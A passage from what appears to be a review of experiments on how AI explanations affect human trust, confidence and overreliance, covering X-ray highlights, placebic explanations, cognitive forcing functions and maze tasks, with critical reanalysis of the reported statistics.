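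In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs. The AI's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%. The researchers then pretended to update the AI and showed everyone the same second session. People's earlier experience had no significant effect on how much they agreed with the AI in the second session, or on how accurate and trustworthy they thought it was. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may start afresh when they hear that a model has changed.

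The two sets of experiments differ in how easily people could check the system's output, which could explain the results. Someone looking for a face can usually see whether a box is in the right place, but the students in Nourani and colleagues' experiments had to search through videos to find what the system had missed. A first impression probably matters more when checking takes effort. The face experiments also had no group without explanations and didn't measure people's confidence in their own answers, so we can't tell from them whether explanations make early experience matter more or less.

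### Do highlights stop people looking elsewhere?

The remaining claim is that highlights anchor attention. If an AI marks a patch on a chest X-ray and calls it pneumonia, a doctor may study the patch and overlook a broken rib.

Between April and September 2022, researchers tested two kinds of explanation with 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with help from a simulated AI called ChestAId, whose advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. The physicians studied each X-ray before seeing the AI's diagnosis. Some then saw boxes marking the regions that supposedly supported the diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the same condition to compare with the patient's. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, so the boxes were probably more sensible than many real heatmaps.

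| | Boxes on the X-ray | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on the advice when the AI was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on the advice when the AI was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes helped physicians use correct advice and saved them a few seconds. When the advice was wrong, physicians usually missed the right diagnosis with either kind of explanation, and the difference of 2.5 percentage points between the two could easily be due to chance. But each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

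The researchers also calculated "simple trust", which is how far a physician's diagnosis moved towards the AI's per second spent on the advice. It was higher with boxes, even when the AI was wrong, and they warn that boxes may encourage people to rely on advice without checking it. But for the same change in diagnosis, this measure is higher when people decide faster. A physician who fully adopts the AI's diagnosis scores 100 / 20 = 5 after 20 seconds, but 100 / 25 = 4 after 25 seconds. Simple trust may therefore have been higher with boxes just because a box takes less time to read than a second X-ray.

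Results for individual X-rays don't fit the idea of captured attention very well. One patient had a broken rib, but the AI sometimes reported a nodule in the lung. When it did, 6 of 27 physicians who saw a box around the supposed nodule found the right diagnosis, compared with 2 of 31 who saw a comparison image. If the box had kept physicians from looking at the ribs, those who saw it should have missed the fracture more often. On a normal X-ray that the AI called pneumonia, the boxes seemed to do harm. With boxes, 6 of 28 physicians correctly called the X-ray normal, compared with 11 of 28 with the comparison image. The boxes couldn't have distracted them from disease elsewhere, because there was none, so they may have taken the box as evidence that something was wrong. These numbers are too small to settle the question.

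The physicians rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0% to 100%. They were more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but the kind of explanation made no significant difference. That counts against the idea that highlights inflate confidence more than other kinds of explanation. Every physician saw some kind of explanation, though, so highlights may still inflate confidence compared with no explanation.

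Eye tracking can show where physicians look, which these measures don't. *How explainable AI affects human performance* cites an experiment on visual quality control that recorded both eye movements and how well people detected faults. In the nurse-scheduling experiment, explanations shifted people's gaze without significantly changing their confidence. To link attention with confidence, researchers could show everyone the same wrong diagnosis, but include a box on the X-ray for only some of them. If the box makes people more confident by keeping them from looking elsewhere, those who spend the least time on the rest of the X-ray should be the most confident.

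People may also pay little attention to a highlight that marks what they expected. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people's attention to an explanation depended on how surprising it was, although the researchers had assumed people would study every explanation equally carefully. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia might glance at a highlight in the expected place and move on. Any confidence gained that way would come from the highlight matching the doctor's suspicion rather than holding the doctor's attention.

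## Does the mere presence of an explanation make a system seem competent?

An explanation may reassure people even if they learn nothing from it. A loan officer who sees a chart explaining each prediction may assume the system is competent because it gives reasons, and then accept a refusal without studying the chart. If so, an empty explanation should raise trust about as much as a real one. Researchers test this with placebic explanations, which look like explanations but carry no information. These seemed to raise trust in one small experiment, but in two later ones people were no more satisfied with them than with no explanation.

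### Empty reasons at a photocopier

The idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

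| Let the experimenter go first | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people habitually grant small favours to anyone who gives a reason, without considering the reason itself. A large favour is more of an inconvenience, so they do consider the reason, and an empty one no longer makes them more likely to agree.

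The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, so the difference between 60% and 93% is about five people. Comparing only those two groups with Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.08. The published result was significant because the researchers combined the people who heard an empty reason with those who heard a real one.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the photocopier experiment with different reasons and did not replicate the original pattern. People were less willing to help someone who didn't want to wait than someone who felt sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Even so, the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) reports more than 1,500 citations of the original study, including recent ones that cite it without caveats.

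The photocopier study also measured willingness to do a favour, and a feeble excuse doesn't make a stranger seem more competent. It is also unclear whether following AI advice is more like doing a small favour or a large one. Refusing a loan is an important decision, which should make the officer pay attention. But accepting the model's prediction takes less effort than checking it, so the officer may treat accepting it like a small favour.

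### Empty explanations from AI systems

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) adapted the photocopier experiment to a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people in Germany, all with an IT background, used it to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app always recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones and ten saw real ones. For example, the placebic version asked for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account", while the real version mentioned what the algorithm calculated from them, such as a minimum calorie intake.

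| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The differences are large, but Eiband and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the groups were small. The second row also fits the illusion of understanding, since people felt they understood the algorithm after reading almost nothing about it.

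But the placebic explanations weren't quite empty. One included a claim that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it, which people without explanations didn't see. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have believed the claim and ignored the reason given for it.

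In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger test with 189 US adults recruited online. Participants chose the age at which fictional people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. In ten practice cases, they saw the best age after each answer. One group got no explanation of it. Another got a placebic explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person. A third got a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long life expectancy should wait because the monthly payments would be larger. All three groups then decided ten more cases without help.

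On the test, people who had seen useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for people who had seen placebic explanations and 2.87 for people who had seen none. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or placebic.

That would fit the idea that only an explanation's presence matters, but people may instead have cared little about the explanations. Distinguishing the two would require ratings of the agent from people who saw no explanations, and that group never met the agent. It did rate the practice session, and was about as satisfied with it as the placebic group (p = .61), although Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that placebic explanations would be more satisfying than none.

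Their earlier chess experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), included the missing comparison. Online workers solved puzzles, and this time an agent recommended moves to all of them. Some saw no explanation, some saw a placebic one such as "This move is the most advantageous", and some saw which tactic the move used. The 96 people who completed the survey were about equally satisfied with the agent in all three groups (p = .85). The researchers suspect that the explanations annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. They also suggest that empty explanations made people more confident in the agent and in themselves, but they did not ask participants about confidence.

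Other experiments have had mixed results. Shymanski and colleagues describe one by Pias and colleagues in which placebic explanations made people agree more with an AI classifier. In another, by Bingjie Liu, placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. If that holds generally, people may give a person, but not a computer, credit for offering a reason.

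A bad explanation can also make a system look worse, so the presence of an explanation is not all that matters. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with bogus explanations, which were plausible but did not match how it reached its predictions.

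### A system that could not see colour

The strongest evidence that explanations make a system seem more competent comes from *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used models that answer questions about pictures and briefly explain each answer. For half of the items, they secretly gave the model a greyscale copy of the picture, while participants always saw it in colour. They used only pictures that the model got right in colour and wrong in greyscale, so that the missing colour caused every mistake.

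The 160 participants were native English speakers with normal colour vision. Half saw only the answers, and half also saw the explanations. After each item, all participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the system could recognise colours, shapes and materials, that it understood the scene, and that it was competent overall. The researchers hoped that explanations would help people realise that the system couldn't see colour. The table gives rough averages across the models and types of picture tested.

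| | Wrong answers, no explanation | Wrong answers, explanation | Right answers, no explanation | Right answers, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Competent overall | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

When the answers were wrong, explanations raised people's ratings of all the system's abilities, including colour recognition, which it lacked. People rated colour recognition a little lower than the other abilities, but they also did so without explanations, so the explanations gave them little help in finding the defect.

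In a study by Sieker and colleagues, explanations narrowed the gap between how competent a system seemed when it was right and when it was wrong. The researchers conclude more broadly that explanations make a system seem more competent regardless of how well it performs. Their figures don't support this for right answers, where explanations slightly lowered the rating of overall competence. Most of that drop came from one model, PJ-X, whose explanations people found less consistent with the pictures.

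The illusion was also modest. A rating of 2 out of 5 still means people disagreed that the system was competent, and they recognised about 90% of the wrong answers as wrong with or without explanations.

The content of the explanations may account for the higher ratings. When one model was asked about the season in a summery picture, it answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had not seen any green but could guess the colour because trees usually are green. Other explanations repeated colours that appeared in the question. A correct colour word gives readers a sensible reason to think that the system can see colour. Explanations that named shapes and materials also gave people some evidence that the system could recognise them, and it may well have been able to do so in greyscale. People were thus drawing reasonable conclusions from misleading text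 rather than responding to the mere presence of an explanation.

Fluency is a possible cause too. When the answers were wrong, people rated the explanations about 3.4 out of 5 for fluency but only 1.8 for matching the picture. The study had no comparison group that saw equally fluent sentences with no information about the picture, so it doesn't show how much of the effect depended on content.

### Trust and responsibility

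Explanations might also affect who seems responsible for a decision. A loan officer who sees an explanation of why a model recommended refusing a loan may start to think of the refusal as the model's decision, and check it less carefully because they don't expect to be blamed for a mistake. The officer could then rely too much on the model without being overconfident in it.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied trust and responsibility in an online experiment in March 2025. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw a model's recommendation and then gave a final answer. For 102 of them, the recommendation came with SHAP values. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was wrong on half of the cars. Participants received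 no feedback on their own accuracy or the model's.

The researchers counted wrong adoptions, in which people gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. There was about one per person. After the last car, participants rated how transparent and how competent the AI seemed, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how strongly each measure was related to the next, with the other measures in the model held constant:

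| From | To | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Perceived transparency | 0.192 |
| Perceived transparency | Trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 |
| Perceived transparency | Responsibility placed on the AI | 0.664 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | Wrong adoptions | 0.265 |
| Responsibility placed on the AI | Wrong adoptions | 0.327 |
| Perceived transparency | Wrong adoptions | −0.255 |

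Overall, people who found the AI more transparent adopted wrong advice more often, even though the coefficient in the last row is negative (−0.255). That coefficient means that among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent adopted wrong advice less often. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both went with more wrong adoptions. Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 through trust and 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 through responsibility, so the total is −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173.

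Finding the AI transparent was also associated with more right adoptions, in which people gave up a wrong answer for the model's right one. The total association was 0.174, almost the same as for wrong adoptions, although the researchers could not reliably trace it to trust or responsibility. People who found the AI transparent seem to have followed it more whether it was right or wrong.

The protective coefficient in these results is for perceived transparency, which is a rating, so it doesn't show that explanations directly protect people from wrong advice. The researchers varied whether people saw SHAP values, and this correlated only weakly with trust (0.097), responsibility (0.100) and wrong adoptions (0.105). With 200 people, correlations that small could easily be due to chance. The last one amounts to about 0.3 extra wrong adoptions per person over the twelve cars.

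### Why a mediator may not be a cause

Matschak and colleagues treat trust and responsibility as mediators, the variables through which explanations affect decisions. This approach is appealing because comparing groups can hide two effects that work in opposite directions. Suppose a loan officer without explanations would follow 40 out of 100 wrong predictions. Charts help the officer spot 6 of those 40 mistakes, but they also raise the officer's trust by 2 points, and each point leads the officer to follow 3 more wrong predictions. The officer still follows 40 − 6 + 2 × 3 = 40, so the charts seem to have done nothing. In the car experiment, the opposing effects did not cancel out, because the effects through trust and responsibility were larger than the protective effect.

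Unfortunately, the same analysis can also find opposing effects that don't exist. Take two invented kinds of participant:

| | Trust without explanations | Trust with explanations | Wrong adoptions in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows little about cars | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Knows a lot about cars | 3 | 4 | 0 |

In this example, explanations raise everyone's trust by 1 point but don't change any decisions. Within each group, people with 2 points more trust make 2 more wrong adoptions. A researcher who didn't know about the participants' knowledge of cars would estimate that each point of trust causes one wrong adoption, and therefore that explanations cause one by raising trust. Since the number of wrong adoptions didn't change, the researcher would also conclude that explanations directly prevent one. Neither effect is real, because only knowledge of cars affects the decisions.

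Randomly assigning the explanations doesn't solve this problem, because trust was not randomly assigned. Matschak and colleagues controlled for participants' age, gender, and knowledge and use of AI, but not for their knowledge of cars.

Another difficulty is that people rated the AI after making all their decisions. One of the statements about responsibility was "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation." Someone who had often switched to the AI's answer could agree with that because it was true. In that case, following the advice would have caused the rating, but the analysis assumes the reverse. The researchers checked whether trust and responsibility might influence each other, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that the decisions affected both.

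A better test would directly vary the proposed mediators, responsibility and trust. To change responsibility, researchers could tell a random half of the participants that they will have to justify their final answers. If shifted responsibility explains the wrong adoptions, this message should reduce them most among people who see explanations. Matschak and colleagues suggest a similar message as a safeguard, reminding users that the final decision is theirs. To change trust, researchers could give participants different information about the model's past accuracy.

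### Telling presence apart from fluency

This evidence doesn't show whether people react to an explanation's presence or to how well it reads. Eiband and colleagues' placebic explanations were short, clear sentences, so fluency could have produced the same trust.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an explanation's presence from that of its content. They attached some explanations of a model's forecasts of household electricity use to the wrong forecasts. These mismatched explanations had the same style and typical length as correct ones but described other cases. Judges estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their confidence out of 5. Their average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with a mismatched one, while their accuracy hardly changed.

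Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. But the judges were the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the result may not apply to people. The rise in confidence with mismatched explanations narrowly missed significance (p = .051). Both kinds of explanation were also fluent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an explanation's presence from the effect of its fluency.

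An experiment with loan officers could do so by varying whether an explanation is informative and whether it is easy to read. Some officers would see only a closed button labelled "Why this prediction?" and rate the system before they could press it. The three accounts predict different patterns of perceived competence:

| Shown with the prediction | If presence matters | If fluency matters | If content matters |
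|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Low | Low | Low |
| Closed button | High | Low | Low |
| Empty, clumsy sentence | High | Low | Low |
| Empty, smooth sentence | High | High | Low |
| Informative, clumsy sentence | High | Low | High |

The sentences should be equally long, because people may take length as a sign of expertise. Every officer should be told the same things about the system's reputation, since people may trust a tool just because it is popular. The officers should also see both right and wrong predictions, because the explanations in the colour experiment affected ratings differently for each.

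Earlier experiments contain hints of a presence effect. Warren and colleagues showed their control group a restated verdict, which is close to a placebic explanation, and it left people as confident as real explanations did. But no group saw the verdict alone, so the restatement may have had no effect. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment, which mostly went unopened, resemble the closed button. But a link points to outside evidence, which people may reasonably find more reassuring than the option to see the system's own explanation.

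## Do people read explanations shallowly, and can that be changed?

Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened the links that came with the AI's answers, yet the links raised average confidence. Other experiments suggest that people skim explanations or skip them. Researchers have tried to change this by making people answer first, by paying more for right answers and by making mistakes easier to see. These measures often reduce overreliance, but their effect on overconfidence is less clear because few of the experiments asked people how sure they were.

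### Habit or choice?

According to dual-process theory, people mostly use heuristic processing, judging quickly from cues, because it takes little effort and usually works. They less often use analytic processing, in which they slowly check the content. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) apply this theory to AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people seldom evaluate each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the system is. A loan officer with this habit would rely on that impression without asking whether past debt collections should add 11 points to a particular applicant's risk.

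Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues propose a rival account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. As an invented example, suppose a wrong decision costs the officer the equivalent of €20, the model is wrong about one applicant in five, and reading the chart would reveal a quarter of its mistakes. Reading it is then worth 20 × 0.2 × 0.25 = €1 per application. If reading takes five minutes, which the officer values at €2, skipping the chart makes sense. Reading it would make sense if mistakes cost more than twice as much, if the chart revealed more than half of them, or if reading took less than half the time.

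On both accounts people satisfice, but the accounts differ on what would make them go further:

| Change | If shallow reading is a habit | If people weigh effort against gain |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward for right answers | Little effect | Less overreliance |
| Mistakes easier to spot in the explanation | Little effect, unless the mistake is striking enough to interrupt the habit | Less overreliance |
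| People must answer or wait before seeing the advice | Less overreliance | Less overreliance, because following the AI no longer saves as much effort |

Most dual-process theorists would reject such a strict version of the habit account because they accept that high stakes can trigger careful thought. But the more they allow for this, the harder it is to distinguish their theory from its rival.

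### Practitioners with and without explanation tools

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested whether tools for explaining models lead people to satisfice. They had reported in 2020 that data scientists over-trusted such tools. This time they recruited 119 machine-learning practitioners, such as data scientists and engineers, through social media and mailing lists. The practitioners explored a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

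A control group had the model and ordinary programming tools, so its members had to write or find code for most explanations. Two groups got ready-made charts, either from SHAP or from a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so its charts can show how it calculates a prediction. Two more groups got interactive tools, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool, which let them edit a person's details and see how the prediction changed.

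| | Control | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used, out of 5 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers | 59% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 42% |

People with explanation tools spent about a fifth as long on the questions as the control group and answered an average of 42% correctly, compared with 59%. That is a drop of 17 percentage points, or more than a quarter of the control group's score, though the paper's abstract describes it as 17% less accurate.

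The difference in time may overstate the difference in how hard people thought. The control group's standard deviation was 17.3 minutes, almost as large as its average, so a few very slow people may account for much of the gap. The control group also had to spend time finding and running code.

Kaur and colleagues expected people to spend longer and answer more accurately with the interactive tools. People who used the tools reported more effort than people who used static charts, but they took no longer and were no more accurate. One participant called the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate". The extra effort apparently went into operating the tools rather than understanding the model.

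To detect satisficing, the researchers wrote five options for each question. One question asked what the model had predicted for a certain person, and why:

- The accurate option was that the model predicted a high income because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones.
- A plausible option gave the same correct prediction with an easier reason, based on charts of how each feature generally affects income.
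- A visually plausible option gave the wrong prediction, pointing to one large negative value in the chart.
- Another plausible option gave the wrong prediction because the person had never married, which appeals to a common assumption about income.
- The inaccurate option simply got the sum the wrong way round.

The researchers counted both options with the correct prediction as right. They grouped the answers as follows, and the last column shows what random guessing would produce:

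| | Control | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 55% | 33% | 26% | 25% | 18% | 20% |
| Plausible, right or wrong | 39% | 58% | 55% | 61% | 65% | 60% |
| Inaccurate | 6% | 10% | 19% | 15% | 17% | 20% |

Kaur and colleagues interpret the larger share of plausible answers as satisficing, or settling for whatever looks reasonable. But three of the five options were plausible, so a person guessing at random would pick a plausible one 60% of the time and get 40% of the questions right. People with SHAP charts or interactive tools answered much as guessers would. They may have been satisficing, or they may have clicked through the questions to collect a $25 gift card. The GAM group's answers fit satisficing better, because its members avoided the inaccurate option.

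In the experiment, the control group was less confident in its answers than the other groups, even though it got more of them right. Across all groups, less confident participants tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.25). We would expect this pattern if explanations cause overconfidence, but the researchers report the group difference without a significance test, and the correlation may only reflect that difference. Writing code may also have lowered the control group's confidence by showing them how much could go wrong.

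### Making people think first

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors' quick judgments. Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea to AI advice, calling such measures cognitive forcing functions. In their experiment, 199 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested substitutes, estimating how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. The AI was right 75% of the time. In the other cases it missed the main source of carbohydrates, which a careful reader could notice by comparing the list with the picture.

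Some people saw the advice and explanation immediately. Under the three forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing them, wait 30 seconds for them, or click a button to ask for them. The researchers analysed the three designs together, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences.

| Identifying the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
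|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did far worse than they would have without it. Accuracy across all meals did not improve either. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people's accuracy when it was right was about (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 72% with immediate advice and (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 67% with forcing. This rough estimate suggests that people also rejected more good advice with forcing. They may have relied more on their own judgment without reading the explanations any better.

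People found the forcing designs more complex. They did best when the advice was wrong in the designs they liked and trusted least, which makes it hard to persuade people to use them. But average ratings of trust and preference did not differ significantly between designs, so the link between performance and low ratings rests on correlations.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants into two halves:

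| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition, immediate advice | High, forcing | Low need for cognition, immediate advice | Low, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best substitute | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking. That holds for the complete task in the last row, where only that group's improvement was significant, but both halves of the participants improved almost equally at finding the right ingredient. The people who benefited most also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the others rated the two about the same.

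The results for immediate advice fit poorly with the idea that overreliance comes from mental laziness. People who enjoyed thinking followed the AI's mistakes 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. But the others more often replaced the AI's wrong answer with a wrong answer of their own, and they didn't correct more of its mistakes.

### Learning as a sign of reading

If people think about an explanation, they should remember something from it. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used this to test whether people had engaged with explanations at all. Volunteers and paid workers online judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, was relevant to three questions. The first measured what people already knew, the second came with help, and the third measured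 what they had learned.

For people who improved, the researchers calculated learning as (after − before) / (1 − before). Someone who went from 50% to 75% would score 0.5, having closed half of the gap to a perfect score. In each experiment, they compared the AI's help with only telling people whether their answer was right.

| Help from the AI | Participants | Learning with this help | Learning when told only right or wrong |
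|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Answer and explanation, after people gave their own answer | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions at the time, but people learned from the explanation only when the AI withheld its answer. The researchers repeated that experiment with new participants and found the same result. People also learned from the same sentences (0.32 to 0.35) when they appeared as feedback without an AI, so the sentences weren't too difficult or uninformative.

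Answering first is one of the forcing designs from the carbohydrate experiment, but here it produced no extra learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may reduce overreliance by making people reflect on what they already know, without making them combine that knowledge with the AI's information. If so, making people think does not necessarily get them to read the explanations.

Both accounts of shallow reading can explain these results. Someone who already has the AI's answer may skip the explanation out of habit, or because reading it would help little. Withholding the answer means people can benefit from the AI only by reading the explanation. This may not be safe, since the AI here was always right and a wrong explanation might also mislead people. When the answer was withheld, arrows on the screen also drew attention to the explanation, whereas in the other designs they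 pointed to the recommended meal.

### When checking is easy or well paid

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort required and the rewards offered in five maze experiments with a total of 731 online workers in the United States. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was usually right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a route that went through a wall.

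When people saw only the AI's answer, they followed its mistakes more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the AI's route made no detectable difference at either size, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone. With written directions, people overrelied on the AI about as much as they did with no explanation.

The researchers then made the mistakes obvious by turning the highlighted route blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them followed a wrong answer.

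In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when people earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, catching every mistake would earn them an average of 10 cents more per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent more at the lower one.

These results fit the cost-benefit account well, and the effect of the bonus is hard to explain by habit alone. They also count against two other mechanisms, at least for mazes. If fluency made explanations convincing, people should have accepted more mistakes with the highlighted route than with the written directions, because the route was easier to take in. If the mere presence of an explanation were enough to convince people, which experiments with placebic explanations try to test, the written directions should have increased overreliance.

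The final experiment is harder to interpret. Seventy-six people could solve a maze with only the AI's answer for full pay, or with an explanation for less pay. They gave up more pay for explanations when the maze was harder and when the explanation was a highlighted route. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as evidence that people weigh costs and benefits, but it shows only that people will give up pay to save effort. They could save even more effort by accepting the route without checking it.

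Mazes are also an unusually favourable case, because people can see that the AI is wrong by glancing at the wall. The researchers point out that methods such as SHAP do not necessarily show whether a prediction is right. The loan officer's chart might reveal almost none of the AI's mistakes. Skimming it would then be sensible, and neither a larger bonus nor a chart that was quicker to read would change that. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques whose explanations take much less work to check than the task itself, and that "maybe we need to build some."

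### Findings from 2025 and 2026

More recent work supports the value of easy checking, but gives mixed results on forcing. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments with AI suggestions, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Some got a partial explanation, meant to make them work out the rest. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people without an explanation, but people with a full explanation did better still. If the main problem were that people don't think unless forced to, one would expect the partial explanation to work best.

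The questions used to make people think also seem to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. In separate interviews with 12 people, however, users found the "what if" questions more helpful. Combining the two brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. Making people think is evidently not enough if the questions don't lead them to the plan's weak points.

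Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce how much biased AI recommendations influenced judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures did especially little for people low in need for cognition. These decisions may have been hard to check, in which case extra thought would have helped little.

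*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in several experiments, including one with 853 people who could not avoid the AI's advice, that people who received advice were less willing to admit they didn't know the answer. Paying them for accuracy made them override the advice more often and get more answers right, but they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than people without advice. Money can therefore make people rely less on an AI while leaving them too ready to commit to an answer. The experiments tested advice rather than explanations, though an explanation could plausibly make people even readier to commit.

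### Do people who enjoy thinking read more carefully?

On either account, people with a high need for cognition should be better protected from bad explanations because they find checking less burdensome, but the evidence is inconsistent. People with a high need for cognition learned more from Gajos and Mamykina's explanations without answers than other participants did (0.39 compared with 0.26), and they benefited more from explanations in the 2025 experiments on paths and spelling. But in Vasconcelos and colleagues' largest mazes, need for cognition did not detectably change the effect of explanations on overreliance.

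Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, even found signs of the opposite. They reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications with an AI's help. Some people saw which features had contributed to each prediction, and others saw more general rules or summaries of the model. In cases where the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, explanations of the individual prediction reduced copying of the wrong answer from about 28% to 11% among people low in need for cognition, but increased it from 17% to about 24% among people high in it.

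People who enjoy thinking may use the extra material in a detailed explanation to build a case for the AI's answer. But the analysis covers only 133 decisions, and the difference between the two kinds of people was barely significant (p = .041). For the job applications, the paper's regression table also implies much higher rates of copying than the text reports, such as 81% instead of 28%, so the percentages are unreliable even if the direction is right. Cau and Spano mention that in one of the original experiments, people with a high need for cognition were more confident but did not overrely less. If so, the people most willing to check the AI's answer would also be the least inclined to think they needed to.

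### Does shallow reading itself make people overconfident?

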